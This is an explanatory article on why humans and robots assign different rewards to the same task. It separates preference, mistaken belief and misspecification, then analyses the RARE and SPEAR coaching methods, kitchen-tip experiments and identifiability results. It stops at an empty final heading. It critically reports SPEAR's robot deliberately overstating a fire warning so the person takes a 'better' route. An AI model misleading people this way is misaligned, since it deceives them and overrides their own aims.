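# Human preference or model disparity: why a human and a robot assign different rewards to the same task

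## What are a human and a robot disagreeing about when their rewards differ?

A reward function assigns a number to each state of a task, or to each action in it, defining what counts as doing the task well. Engineers give reward functions to robots and also use them to describe people. If someone keeps choosing one way of doing a job over another, a robot can look for a reward function that explains those choices. When a robot works beside a person, their reward functions often differ. For example, the person might walk around a spot that the robot's reward function doesn't penalize, or load a dishwasher in an order that takes longer.

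A human and a robot can assign different rewards to the same task for several reasons. The person may want different things from the task, or weigh them differently, even when they have the facts right. This is a difference in preference. The person may instead have different beliefs about the rules of the task or the results of each action, which is a model disparity. The robot may also be wrong, because its reward function omits or misweighs something or because it relies on a wrong account of how people choose. This is usually called misspecification. It matters which of these the robot faces, because a good response to one can be a bad response to another.

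### The parts of a task

Researchers usually describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states s (such as where a walker stands) and a set of actions a (such as a step north). The reward r(s, a) is a number that scores taking action a in state s. The dynamics, or transition function, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ next. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to rewards that arrive later. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists use this framework to infer people's aims from their behaviour.

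A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, possibly at random. The value V of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from there onwards. Under the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead. The quantity in square brackets, for a given action a, is called Q(s, a), and an agent that chooses well takes the action with the highest Q.

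Q depends on both r and p. People act on Q, and the p in it is their own belief about what will happen, which may be wrong. Their choices therefore always reflect both what they want and what they expect. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, makes a related point with chess, where the reward is easy to specify exactly: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for every other position. A player guards the queen only because losing it makes a win less likely. Someone who watched a few games without knowing the rules could easily conclude that players value queens for their own sake.

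### How people choose, according to the usual model

Reward learning means inferring a reward function from human feedback, such as demonstrations, comparisons or corrections. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch that uses observed behaviour. In either case, the robot needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on reward. Assuming that people always pick the best option is a poor choice, because a single mistake would rule out the true reward function.

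The common fix is to assume that people are noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational". Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the formula in a general form. A person picks an option c from a set of options, and each option stands for some course of behaviour with an expected total reward R(c). Then

P(c) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′. Better options are exponentially more likely, and the coefficient β sets how strongly. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always chooses the best option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats this as the standard model of human decisions in reward learning, and notes that most methods hold β fixed as a measure of how noisy the feedback is overall.

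Many kinds of behaviour fit the formula. When a person compares two robot motions, the options are those two motions. When a person demonstrates a task, Jeon and colleagues take the options to be every path the person could have demonstrated. A person with an off switch can let the robot carry on or stop it where it is, so pressing the switch is evidence that what the robot was about to do was worse than standing still.

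The randomness can be interpreted in two ways, which give the same formula but differ in a way that matters later. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain it, people don't choose at random. They pick the best option given things the observer can't see, such as a sore knee that morning, and their choices look random only because the observer lacks that information. Work on inverse reinforcement learning usually treats the policy itself as random.

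### A short route and a long one

Suppose a person and a robot both fetch water from a well. One route takes 4 steps and runs along the edge of a cliff. The other loops inland and takes 8. Each step has a reward of −1, and a fall has a reward of −100. The trip is short, so later rewards count in full (γ = 1). The robot knows that the ground is stable and the chance of a fall is zero. It therefore values the short route at −4 and the long one at −8, but the person takes the long one.

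Shaheen, West and Zhang used similar numbers with real participants in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. Their grid-world games gave −1 for each step, −100 for falling into a hole and 10 for reaching a cookie. They solved every map twice, once with stable ground and once with a one-in-three chance of slipping towards a hole from any tile next to it. The reward function was the same both times, but the best path could run right past the holes on stable ground and kept away from them on slippery ground.

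The person at the cliff may simply think the edge is slippery. If they estimate the chance of falling somewhere along the short route as p, they expect a penalty of 4 + 100p on that route, compared with 8 on the long one. They will therefore prefer the long route when p is above 4%. Such an estimate is plausible, since 4% over four steps is only about 1% per step. Here the robot should tell them the ground is stable. If they believe it, they will start taking the short route and be better off by their own standards.

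But perhaps the person knows the ground is stable and hates the drop anyway. If walking beside it is worse for them by d points, they lose 4 + d points on the short route and will go inland if d is above 4. The robot has nothing to correct, so it should adapt, for instance by expecting them on the inland path and meeting them there.

Another possibility is that birds nest along the cliff and each passer-by disturbs them, doing m points of damage. The person knows about the nests. The robot's designers didn't think of them, but would have counted the damage if they had. If m is above 4, the long route is better, and the robot should take it too. The robot's reward function needs to be corrected to include the damage.

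All three can be true at once. The person goes inland whenever

100p + d + m > 4

and that is one inequality with three unknowns. Take someone who puts the chance of a fall at 2% and also dislikes the edge by 2.5 points. Neither would be enough alone, but together they come to 4.5. Tell this person that the ground is stable and they switch to the short route, still disliking it. A robot that judged by the switch would conclude that the trouble had been a false belief all along, which is only about half right.

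With β = 1 and the robot's own numbers, the formula gives the long route a probability of 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 1.8%, so the person could have taken it once by mistake, but probably not repeatedly. If the person goes inland nine times out of ten, no value of β makes the robot's numbers fit, because the formula never gives the worse of two options more than half the probability. Something must be making the short route worse for the person than the robot's numbers imply.

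The formula does not show what the person and the robot disagree about. If p is 10%, or d is 10, or m is 10, with the other two at zero, the short route is worth −14 to the person and the probability of the long route is 99.75%. After a hundred more trips to the same well, the robot would be very sure that something adds about 10 points to the short route, but it would know no more about the source. Shaheen and colleagues observe more generally that feedback alone is often not enough to tell where a deviation comes from.

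How fast the robot becomes sure depends on β, and a wrong β is itself a misspecification. Suppose the robot gives 90% probability to its own numbers and 10% to the person disliking the edge by 10 points, then sees the person take one inland trip. With β = 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the dislike from 10% to 86%. With β = 0.1, which describes a much more erratic walker, it rises only to 15%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high is especially harmful to reward inference. The example shows why one would expect this, since the robot then treats accidents as deliberate choices. The same paper found that a noisy chooser can approximate many systematic human biases if the robot learns β from data. That helps, but a low β makes the robot mistake the person's false belief about the cliff for carelessness.

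Every wrong response to the long walk has drawbacks. Standard reward learning makes what Shaheen and colleagues call the matched-dynamics assumption, that the person giving feedback has the same, correct dynamics in mind as the robot. With p fixed at zero, the robot can only account for the person's belief that the ground is slippery by changing the learned reward, so it records a dislike of edges worth about 10 points. At another cliff, where the ground is just as solid and the detour takes 8 extra steps instead of 4, the robot will take the detour every time to satisfy a preference the person doesn't have.

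The opposite mistake is to explain something when the person isn't missing any information. Telling a person who hates heights that the ground is stable changes nothing and probably irritates them. The mistake is worse in the nests example, where a robot that talks the person out of the long route saves 4 steps but does 10 points of damage. Reward coaching, in which a robot infers which part of the reward a person seems not to know and explains it to them, risks making this mistake.

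### Not knowing a rule, not knowing the dynamics, wanting something else

A model disparity can sit in two different places in the decision process, and researchers have built quite different methods around each.

The human and the robot may disagree about the reward itself. In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes assume that a person who acts poorly is reasoning well from an incomplete reward function. Their test case is a Sudoku variant with coloured blocks on a six-by-six board. No colour may appear twice in a row, and no block may touch another of its own colour, even diagonally. A player who has missed the second rule will make moves that are sensible under the first. In the cliff example, a person would make the same kind of error if they thought that the edge path was closed to walkers and carried a fine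 of 5 points. They would be right about the ground but wrong about the rules, so the robot should correct their understanding of the rules instead of telling them that the ground is stable.

The other thing they can disagree about is the dynamics, meaning how the world works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) argue in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that behaviour that looks poor in the real world may be near-optimal under the person's own beliefs about the dynamics. Their examples include hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road, where the driver still wants to stay on the road. They point out that an algorithm that overlooks the difference between the person's believed dynamics and the real ones will learn an incorrect reward function.

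The person may be mistaken about the dynamics of the robot itself. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, imagine a robot vacuum that can clean most floors but gets stuck on hardwood. It cleans the whole house except the hardwood living room, and its owner, unaware of the limitation, gives it a low rating. A learner that assumed the rating reflected only the owner's reward function would penalize a sensible decision. Conversely, an owner who believes the robot is built to clean one room at a time may give it a high rating for getting stuck in the living room and slowly cleaning it. Gong and Zhang therefore model the person with two separate hidden quantities, a reward function and a belief about the robot's dynamics, and treat every rating as depending on both.

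The border between rules and dynamics depends partly on how the modeller writes the problem down. Tabrez and colleagues open with an operator who commands a fleet of drones in a search and rescue operation and sends one beyond its flight range, the sort of mistake they say their robot could explain. The operator presumably knows that losing a drone is bad but is wrong about how far it can fly, which is a fact about dynamics. A modeller can also code this mistake as a missing penalty on distant places, and the operator's behaviour within that one mission will look the same. But if the drone later gets a bigger battery, an operator who has learned that a distant ridge is a bad place to send drones will keep avoiding it, while one who has learned the drone's range will not.

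Wanting something else differs in kind from having a false belief, because no fact would remove it. Under the definition of preference above, the test is what the person would do if they had the facts right. At the cliff, the test is whether they would still go inland once they knew that the ground was stable. This is clear as a definition, though it refers to a state of knowledge that the person may never be in. The test also separates preference from belief when both affect a choice. For example, someone might put the chance of a fall at only 1% but count a fall as a loss of 500 points rather than 100. Their expected loss is 5 points, so they take the long way. How they weigh a fall is a preference and the 1% is a false belief, and they take the detour only because of both. If the belief were corrected, the unusual weighting would no longer affect their choice, at least at this cliff.

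Zhang (2020), in *Reconciling Model Discrepancies in Human-Robot Teams*, divides the possible differences differently, into goals, plans or behaviour, domain dynamics, and the cognitive model, meaning how an agent computes its decisions. The last category adds the case of a person who wants the right thing and knows all the facts but still plans badly because the problem is too big to think through. Tabrez and colleagues assume this possibility away, and the noisily rational model represents it only through β.

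### Who is right depends on what the robot is for

In the cliff example, disliking the edge and having a reward function that omits nests seemed to be separate cases, the first calling for adaptation and the second for repair. Whether they are separate depends on whose reward the robot is supposed to maximise.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which the human and the robot receive exactly the same payoff, but only the human observes the parameters that determine it. If the person dislikes the edge by 10 points, the correct value of taking them along the short route is −14, and a robot that estimates −4 is wrong. For a robot that exists to serve this one person, an unmodelled preference is therefore a misspecification, and adapting to the person is the same as repairing the model. False beliefs are still a separate matter, because a person who wrongly fears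 a fall shares the robot's goal but predicts the outcome less accurately. A robot that serves them well would tell them so.

A game with fixed rules is the reverse case. If two red blocks touch on the Sudoku board, the move is wrong, whatever the player prefers. Tabrez and colleagues can assume that their robot has the complete and true reward function because someone wrote the rules before play began. The same would be true of chess. But the rules settle only what counts as winning, not whether the player cares much about winning.

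Most tasks that people would want a robot for involve both task success and personal preference. *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (2024) splits a person's reward into these two parts. The preferences are weighted differently from person to person, and the robot cannot fully observe them. The split makes sense for a care robot, since other people can usually tell whether the spoon reaches the mouth, but how fast it should travel is up to the person eating. Deciding which features belong in which part is difficult, and the person and the designer may disagree about that too.

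Some researchers deliberately give the robot a different reward from the human's. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a case where the robot should maximise its own reward function, which the human may come to adopt after watching the robot's actions and their outcomes. The robot can choose actions that teach the human, including deliberate failures. According to Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2020), in *A Survey of Mental Modeling Techniques in Human–Robot Teaming*, this line of work assumes that the robot knows a "true" utility function for the team while the human follows a possibly incorrect one. They put "true" in quotation marks, and the caution seems justified. The assumption may be reasonable for a rescue team with a stated mission, where the robot can plan around a member's dislike of cliffs without changing the mission. But when one person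 is fetching their own water, it is hard to see where a truer reward than theirs would come from.

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, observe that earlier methods typically update only one party's model. The robot updates its model when it learns from a human expert's demonstrations, and the human does so when coached by a robot that is treated as the expert. They doubt that either party usually starts with a complete model, and they define the truth about a task to include facts about the environment and each side's abilities and preferences. By that definition, the person at the cliff and the robot could each be missing something, since the person has never heard that the ground is stable and the robot has no record of the nests.

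## How does a robot coach a person's reward?

When a robot takes a person's detour as a sign that they are missing information, it has to work out what they don't know. Tabrez and colleagues built a method for this in 2019 called Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE). It runs while the person and robot work on a shared task, so the robot also has to decide whether telling the person is worth the time an interruption takes.

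### Guessing what the person knows

RARE needs a reward function that splits into separate components. The paper's example is a grid of squares where entering the top left corner earns 10 points and entering the top right corner earns 100. For each component, the robot keeps a yes/no variable for whether the person knows about it. With two components, the person may know about both rewards, only the 10, only the 100, or neither.

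The robot can't observe these variables, so it infers them from how the person moves. For each combination of values they could take, it takes the reward function such a person would have and trains a policy to maximize it. The policy and the dynamics together give the probability of moving from any square to any other. The robot uses these probabilities to build a hidden Markov model, which describes a process that an observer sees only through its effects, for each candidate reward function. Each model gives a likelihood for the path the person has taken so far.

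In *An Explainable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Enabling Robots to Coach Humans*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes walk through the grid example step by step. At first the person could be heading for either corner, so the robot learns nothing useful. Then the person turns towards the 10 points. Someone who knew about the 100 points would have gone the other way, so the best explanation is that this person doesn't know about them.

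With n components there are 2ⁿ candidate reward functions, each with its own policy to train, so 3 components give 8 candidates and 20 give 1,048,576. Tabrez and Hayes, in *Improving Human-Robot Interaction through Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that this growth easily makes RARE intractable. One of their remedies is to assume in advance that the person knows certain components. If the robot assumes the person knows 15 of 20 components, only 32 candidates remain, but the robot can't discover that the person has missed one of those 15.

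There is also a problem with how RARE turns likelihoods into confidence. Tabrez and colleagues propose a softmax:

P(oᵢ | s) = exp(P(T | oᵢ)) / Σ exp(P(T | oⱼ))

Here T is the observed path, oᵢ is the hidden Markov model for candidate i, s is the current state and the sum runs over all the candidates. The formula makes the estimate proportional to the exponential of the likelihood, although the paper describes it as proportional to the likelihood itself. Suppose the path has a likelihood of 0.02 under one candidate and 0.0001 under the only other. Bayes' rule with equal priors gives the first candidate a probability of 99.5%, because the path is 200 times as likely under it. The softmax gives that candidate only 50.5%, because softmax depends on the difference between the likelihoods, and both are close to zero.

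The likelihood of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it is usually small, and more evidence can move the softmax closer to an even split. If each step has a probability of 0.8 under one candidate and 0.5 under the other, the softmax gives the better candidate 57.4% after 5 steps but only 50.3% after 20. Bayes' rule gives it 91.3% and then 99.99%. Even if the path had a probability of 1 under one candidate and 0 under the other, the softmax would give the first only 73.1%. Taking the logarithm of each likelihood first would solve the problem, because exp(log L) is L, and the working software may well have done that.

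### When to speak and what to say

The robot has its own work to do, and talking takes time away from it. RARE handles this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the whole state and acts on its probabilities for the hidden part. Here, the hidden part is what the person knows. The robot can take a physical action, such as placing a block, or explain a component, which switches the person's variable for that component to true. The model also includes the person's next moves, which the robot can predict once it assumes what they know.

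The planner can then compare the two uses of a turn. In the grid, telling someone about the larger reward gains 90 points if they didn't know about it and nothing if they did. If an interruption loses 5 points and the person always believes the robot, speaking raises the expected reward whenever the chance that they don't know is above 5/90, or about 5.6%. The softmax problem is therefore serious, because a robot whose estimate stays near 50% would interrupt almost everyone, including people who were plainly on their way to the 100.

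A separate algorithm chooses the content of the explanation. It starts from the robot's estimate of the person's reward function, simulates the person continuing to the end of the task, and adds up the points they would get under the true reward function. It then repeats the simulation for every reward function with exactly one more component than the person's, and keeps the one that leads to the highest total. Finally, it fills in a template saying that if the person performs a certain action, they will fail the task in a certain state because of a certain reward. The designer supplies the wording for each action, state and reward.

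One line of the printed algorithm appears to assign a value in the wrong direction. When a candidate component beats the best score so far, its score should become the new best, but the printed line replaces the candidate's score with the old best. The best score then never rises above what the person would get without help, so the algorithm selects the last component in the list that helps at all. If three missing components would add 50, 20 and 5 points, and the algorithm checked them in that order, the robot would explain the one worth 5.

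Adding one component at a time can fail even with that line corrected. Suppose a building has three exit routes of 4, 6 and 10 steps. Each step scores −1, and each of the two shorter routes has a fire that scores −100. A visitor who knows about neither fire takes the 4-step route and scores −104. If the robot mentions only the fire on that route, the visitor switches to the 6-step route and scores −106. If it mentions only the other fire, the visitor stays on the 4-step route. Neither explanation improves on −104, so the algorithm gives none, although mentioning both fires would lead the visitor to take the safe 10-step route and score −10.

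### The Sudoku study

Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE with 26 people from a university, aged 18 to 30, all with science or engineering backgrounds. Each played the colour Sudoku with Sawyer, a Rethink Robotics arm. The person and the robot filled the board at the same time, each starting with the nearest row and working towards the middle, where an early block could make the last rows impossible to complete. Before placing a block, participants had to put it in a staging area and solve a multiplication problem, which gave the robot time to object. They could then take the block back or place it permanently.

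Sawyer interrupted when a staged block would make the board unsolvable. In the control condition it said only that the move would lead to failure. In the justification condition it also explained which rule the players would end up breaking. Some participants never staged a bad block, so they heard no warning, and the researchers treated them as a third group.

Eight of the ten games in the control condition ended in failure, compared with two of the ten in the justification condition. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2.3% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The researchers hadn't expected the gap, because the robot warned both groups before the move that lost the game. Survey answers suggest that participants in the control condition didn't trust the warning. The move looked fine to them, and one wrote that the robot "did not give details regarding the wrong step". Of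 the two who failed despite getting reasons, one was too absorbed in the game to take in what the robot was saying, and the other had started to see it as a competitor.

Participants also rated the robot on seven-point scales. Those who got reasons found it more helpful than either the control group (p < 0.009) or the uninterrupted group (p = 0.013) did. They rated it more intelligent than the uninterrupted group did (p = 0.003), but the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.225). The groups did not differ significantly in how sociable they found the robot.

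Comparisons with the uninterrupted group are hard to interpret, because it included only people who made no errors. If the two interrupted groups had ten members each, as the failure counts suggest, the uninterrupted group had only six. Those six may have been better at the puzzle, and they had little reason to call a silent robot helpful. The comparison between the two interrupted groups is sounder, since the robot treated them alike until the first warning. There, giving reasons made the robot seem more helpful and prevented failures, but didn't clearly make it seem more intelligent.

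The study is good evidence that giving reasons helps, but weaker evidence that the robot had worked out what people didn't know. The researchers taught everyone the rules before the game and checked their understanding with one-move puzzles, so a participant who staged a fatal block had probably failed to look far enough ahead. RARE assumes that people don't make that kind of error. One participant said that after Sawyer's help they "learnt to think of moves ahead", which sounds like better planning rather than a newly learned rule. The robot had also trained on every solution of the board, so it could recognise a fatal move without inferring what the player believed. A third condition with reasons chosen at random would have shown how much the inference added.

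### Where preference drops out

RARE can't infer that a person wants something different from what the robot wants. It assumes that the person is rational, that the robot knows the true reward function, and that the person's version differs from the robot's only by leaving things out. Tabrez and colleagues say that they don't consider people who imagine a reward that isn't there. Every candidate for the person's reward function is therefore a subset of the robot's, so none can include a preference that the robot doesn't share.

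The walker at the cliff knows that the ground is stable but hates the drop. Suppose the robot's reward function has one component for reaching the water and another of −1 per step. If the walker knew both components and chose by the noisily rational formula with β = 1, they would take the inland route, which is four steps longer, 1.8% of the time. If they didn't know about the step penalty, they would have no reason to favour either route and would go inland half the time. If the robot starts with equal priors on these two explanations, Bayes' rule gives the second a probability of 96.5% after one inland trip. The robot will then tell the walker about the four extra steps, which they can already see. It never considers the dislike of the drop, however many trips it observes, because none of its candidate explanations includes it.

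When the robot explains the penalty for steps, it sets that variable to true in its model, yet the walker still goes inland. Refusing to change course after hearing the facts is some of the best evidence of a preference that a robot could get, but RARE can't represent a person who knows the facts and disagrees. At best, the robot can decide that its explanation didn't work and try again.

Refusal doesn't prove a preference either. In the Sudoku games, most participants who ignored the robot's bare warnings seem to have doubted that it was right, and they presumably still wanted to finish the puzzle.

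In the Sudoku game, players' preferences could differ in little besides how much they cared about winning. The robot tracked whether players knew the two rules and the reward for victory, so it would have had to treat a player who didn't care about finishing as one who didn't know that finishing was the goal. The participant who became competitive was the closest case to a real difference in aims. If they wanted to beat the robot rather than complete the board with it, explaining a rule would not have resolved that difference.

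Reddy, Dragan and Levine instead assumed that the person misunderstands the dynamics, but that would account no better for the walker who hates the drop.

### Explaining several things at once

In 2021, the same research group proposed SPEAR, a successor to RARE. Tabrez and Hayes give two reasons for it in *Mediating Trust and Influence in Human-Robot Interaction via Explainable AI*. RARE corrects one mistake at a time, which is tedious. It also ignores what the listener knows about the world, so its explanations may mean nothing to them. For example, a first-time visitor to a building may not know what to do about a fire near Conference Room 3, but will understand that the north half of the building is on fire.

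Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025), in *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*, set out the method in full. The robot simulates the person following their estimated policy and marks the states where they would lose too much reward. It has a stock of yes/no descriptions, such as "in the central hallway", each with a cost that may reflect how long it takes to say. SPEAR then looks for the cheapest set of descriptions that covers all the marked states:

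minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + L Σₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ, subject to Σⱼ uᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every marked state i

xⱼ is 1 if the robot uses description j and 0 otherwise, and cⱼ is that description's cost. uᵢⱼ is 1 if description j covers marked state i, so the constraint requires the robot to cover every marked state at least once. vₖⱼ is 1 if description j also covers step k of the route the robot wants the person to take. L is a large penalty that discourages the robot from warning people off the right route.

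SPEAR can mark several states before the robot speaks, so it suits the building with two fires better than RARE does. It also handled nearly 10,000 descriptions within 50 seconds, while an earlier exact method took one to two minutes with just 10.

SPEAR gains some of this flexibility by letting the robot exaggerate. In one of the paper's examples, the robot says that the centre hallway is on fire when only parts of it are burning. The person wrongly believes that the other parts are burning too but leaves by the best route, so the message counts as a success. Formally, the robot adds a correction to the person's existing reward function, and the correction is good enough if the person's new policy scores above an expert-set threshold on the *target* reward function.

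A person's own tastes could in principle survive this, since the robot adds to their reward function rather than replacing it. But the success criterion leaves those tastes out. If someone wants to fetch their medicine from an unburnt part of the hallway, the overstated warning stops them from getting it, and the robot's score doesn't change. The paper suggests adjusting the threshold to each user's risk tolerance. That would let a robot accept more unusual behaviour, but it still couldn't distinguish a preference from a mistake.

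Tabrez and colleagues tested the explanations in two user studies, both using the same five tasks about navigation, fire rescue and table cleaning. In the first, 12 graduate researchers in AI and robotics ranked three ways of conveying the same update. One gave raw coordinates, another described the exact states in words, and the third used a looser description, such as "cereals" instead of naming two boxes. Nine of the 12 said they would choose the looser version for further tasks. In the simpler navigation tasks, though, participants tended to rank the raw coordinates above the exact description.

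The second study compared explanations of reward with step-by-step instructions. The researchers recruited 38 people online and gave half of them statements about which places or outcomes were bad, and the other half a plan to follow. Both groups chose well, averaging 4.31 correct choices out of five in the reward group and 4.74 in the plan group, a difference that wasn't significant. But the reward group had accurate knowledge of the task in 4.11 cases out of five, compared with 1.82 in the plan group. They also trusted the system more, rating it 5.83 out of 7 against 4.66. This is an advantage of coaching about reward, because people who know why a route is bad can use that knowledge when the situation changes and are better able to object.

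However, participants had little to object to. The researchers told them that the system would reveal hidden details of each scenario, so the assumption that they lacked information was true by design. The scenarios also fixed the objectives of the figure in the picture.

In the cleaning task, the person thinks certain objects on a table are trash, and the robot explains that throwing them away carries a bad reward. This coaching can be artificial, because in someone's own kitchen the owner largely decides whether a box of cereal is trash.

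### Tips for running a kitchen

Another approach is to coach people without modelling their reward. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, recorded how people played a game, compared their moves with good play, and turned the difference that lost the most reward into a one-line tip. They scored each tip by replacing people's recorded actions with the ones it recommends and adding up Q*, the total reward from an action if all later play is optimal. The score therefore favours tips that prevent large losses of reward over tips that prevent common mistakes. To keep the calculation feasible, they assumed that following a tip wouldn't much change which situations a player ran into.

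In the game, the player manages a virtual kitchen that has to produce four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Workers with different strengths must chop, cook and plate each burger, in that order. The chef cooks a burger in 4 steps but takes 6 to plate one, while the server takes 12 steps to cook and 1 to plate. With the full staff of chef, sous-chef and server, the best possible time is 20 steps. In a harder version, the chef goes on holiday after two rounds. The best possible time is then 34 steps, and to reach it the server must cook two of the burgers, despite taking 12 steps for each.

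Bastani and colleagues first collected games from 355 people who saw no tips. They then randomly assigned new players to four groups, using 1,317 players for the fully staffed version and 1,011 for the version where the chef leaves. One group got the algorithm's tip, and another got the tip that earlier players had voted for. A third got a tip from a simpler program that looked for frequent differences from optimal play but ignored how much each one hurt the player's result. The last group got no tip. The averages below are for the final round without the chef.

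| Source of the tip | Tip | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.82 |
| Algorithm | Server should cook twice | 37.14 |
| Earlier players | Server should cook once | 37.62 |
| Simpler program | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.37 |

On average, the algorithm's tip closed a modest 0.68 of the 3.82 steps between untipped players and perfect play, or about 18%. But 19% of the players who saw it reached a perfect score in the last round, compared with under 1% in every other group. In the easier, fully staffed version, where the tip was that the chef should never plate, 35% of players who saw it played perfectly, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. The simpler program's tip hurt performance in the version without the chef, although it was part of optimal play. It concerned the end of the game, when it was too late to save much time.

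Many players at first resisted the algorithm's tip, which was the best one. They had learned in the early rounds that the server shouldn't cook, and they followed the weaker advice from earlier players more readily. Compliance with the algorithm's tip more than doubled over four rounds. Several players wrote that they had ignored it, run into trouble, then tried it and done better. Others were never persuaded, and one complained that the server "took so much longer to cook".

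Nearly all the published comments are about whether the tip works, which is a matter of belief. The rise in compliance fits the idea that players doubted the tip, since a player who disliked it for some other reason would be less likely to change their mind after a few more rounds. But the experiment could hardly have detected a different preference, because the reward function was −1 per step, the bonus depended on the number of steps, and the survey covered the tip and players' strategies but not their aims.

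Some players may well have had other aims. In the final four rounds without the chef, a perfect round earned a bonus of 75 cents and a round of 37 or 38 steps earned 15 cents. A player who found the puzzle tedious could reasonably decide that the extra 60 cents wasn't worth the effort of thinking it through. In the data, that player would look like someone who hadn't understood how to use the server.

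The problem grows when the same method is applied to real work. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025), the journal version of the paper, compares the game to managers assigning tasks to employees and to delivery workers choosing which orders to accept. A courier might turn down certain orders because they don't know the orders pay well, or because the route feels unsafe at night. Either way the courier earns less, so the records would show a costly difference from the optimal policy, and the algorithm could generate the same tip in both cases.

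*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does separate the coach's reward from the learner's, but for another purpose. It treats coaching as a two-player game, using the example of someone learning to fly a racing drone through gates. The learner's reward is how well they perform with the coach's help. The coach's reward is how well the learner would perform alone, so the coach may withdraw help and accept worse flying for a while. Neither reward accounts for a learner who is content to keep flying with help.

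## Can behaviour alone separate a preference from a belief?

RARE and the kitchen tips both treat a poor choice as a sign that someone lacks information. They need an assumption like this because a robot can't work out people's beliefs and preferences from their behaviour alone, even if it watches for so long that it knows exactly how often a person takes each action in each state. Economists call this an identification problem. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together leave only one possible value for it, and here they leave infinitely many.

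### What a policy reveals

Rawat and Rust set out the problem for people who choose by the noisily rational formula. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the person takes action a in state s. With β = 1, this probability is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), so comparing two actions a and b gives

log [ π(a | s) / π(b | s) ] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Behaviour therefore shows how much better the person thinks one action is than another, but not the Q values themselves or how each one divides into immediate reward and expected future value.

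For the walker who goes inland on 99.75% of trips, the logarithm of the odds is 6. If p is the chance they give to a fall and d stands for anything else they hold against the edge, the inland route is better for them by 100p + d − 4 points, so

100p + d = 10

Any p and d that add up to 10 fit equally well, such as p = 3% and d = 7, and even perfect knowledge of the person's habits can't rule any of these pairs out.

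Preferences and beliefs are harder to separate in larger problems. A policy for |S| states with |A| actions in each contains |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Rawat and Rust count 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns in the discount factor, rewards and beliefs about dynamics that produce the policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 431 unknowns but only 30 free numbers in the policy.

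The paper's formula is slightly inexact. It counts 30 rewards, though there are 40 state-action pairs, and 400 transition probabilities, though only 360 can vary freely. A strict count gives 401 parameters. Beliefs account for 360 of these, and their number grows with the square of the number of states, so they soon far outnumber the other parameters.

### Two ways to fit the same behaviour

One reward function always fits. Set r(s, a) = log π(a | s), so that an action the person always takes scores 0 and one they take half the time scores −0.69. To check that it works, take the Bellman equation for a noisily rational chooser, which has the logarithm of a sum where the ordinary equation has a maximum:

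V(s) = log Σₐ exp[ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

If V = 0 in every state, the term for the future vanishes, and the right-hand side becomes the logarithm of the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is log 1 = 0. V = 0 therefore solves the equation, Q(s, a) equals log π(a | s), and the choice formula reproduces exactly the policy the robot observed.

The dynamics don't affect this calculation because they are multiplied by zero. The reward therefore fits the person's behaviour whatever they believe, and it describes someone who values each habitual action for its own sake. A robot that used it would imitate the walker perfectly at this cliff, but would still take the long way round if somebody levelled the ground. Few engineers would choose such a reward deliberately, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that many methods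 tacitly assume a demonstrator who considers only the present action.

The other way to fit the same behaviour is potential-based shaping, which Rawat and Rust take from work by Ng and colleagues in 1999. Pick any function h that gives a number, called a potential, to each state. Then replace the reward with

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

The person now receives the expected potential of the next state in advance and gives it back on leaving that state. This subtracts h(s) from V(s) and from Q(s, a) for every action a available in s, so the differences between the actions' values and the policy stay the same.

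Cao and colleagues prove that there are no other possibilities once the dynamics and the discount factor are given. For any policy that gives every action some chance, and any function v, exactly one reward produces that policy with v as its value function:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The log-policy reward is the case v = 0. Since v can take any value at each state, there are as many free choices as states. In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, the policy provides only 30 independent numbers to determine 40 rewards, which leaves 10 undetermined even though the robot knows the dynamics. The theorem holds for any transition probabilities, so every belief about the dynamics has its own family of rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly, and behaviour alone can't rule out any of these beliefs.

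### When the difference starts to matter

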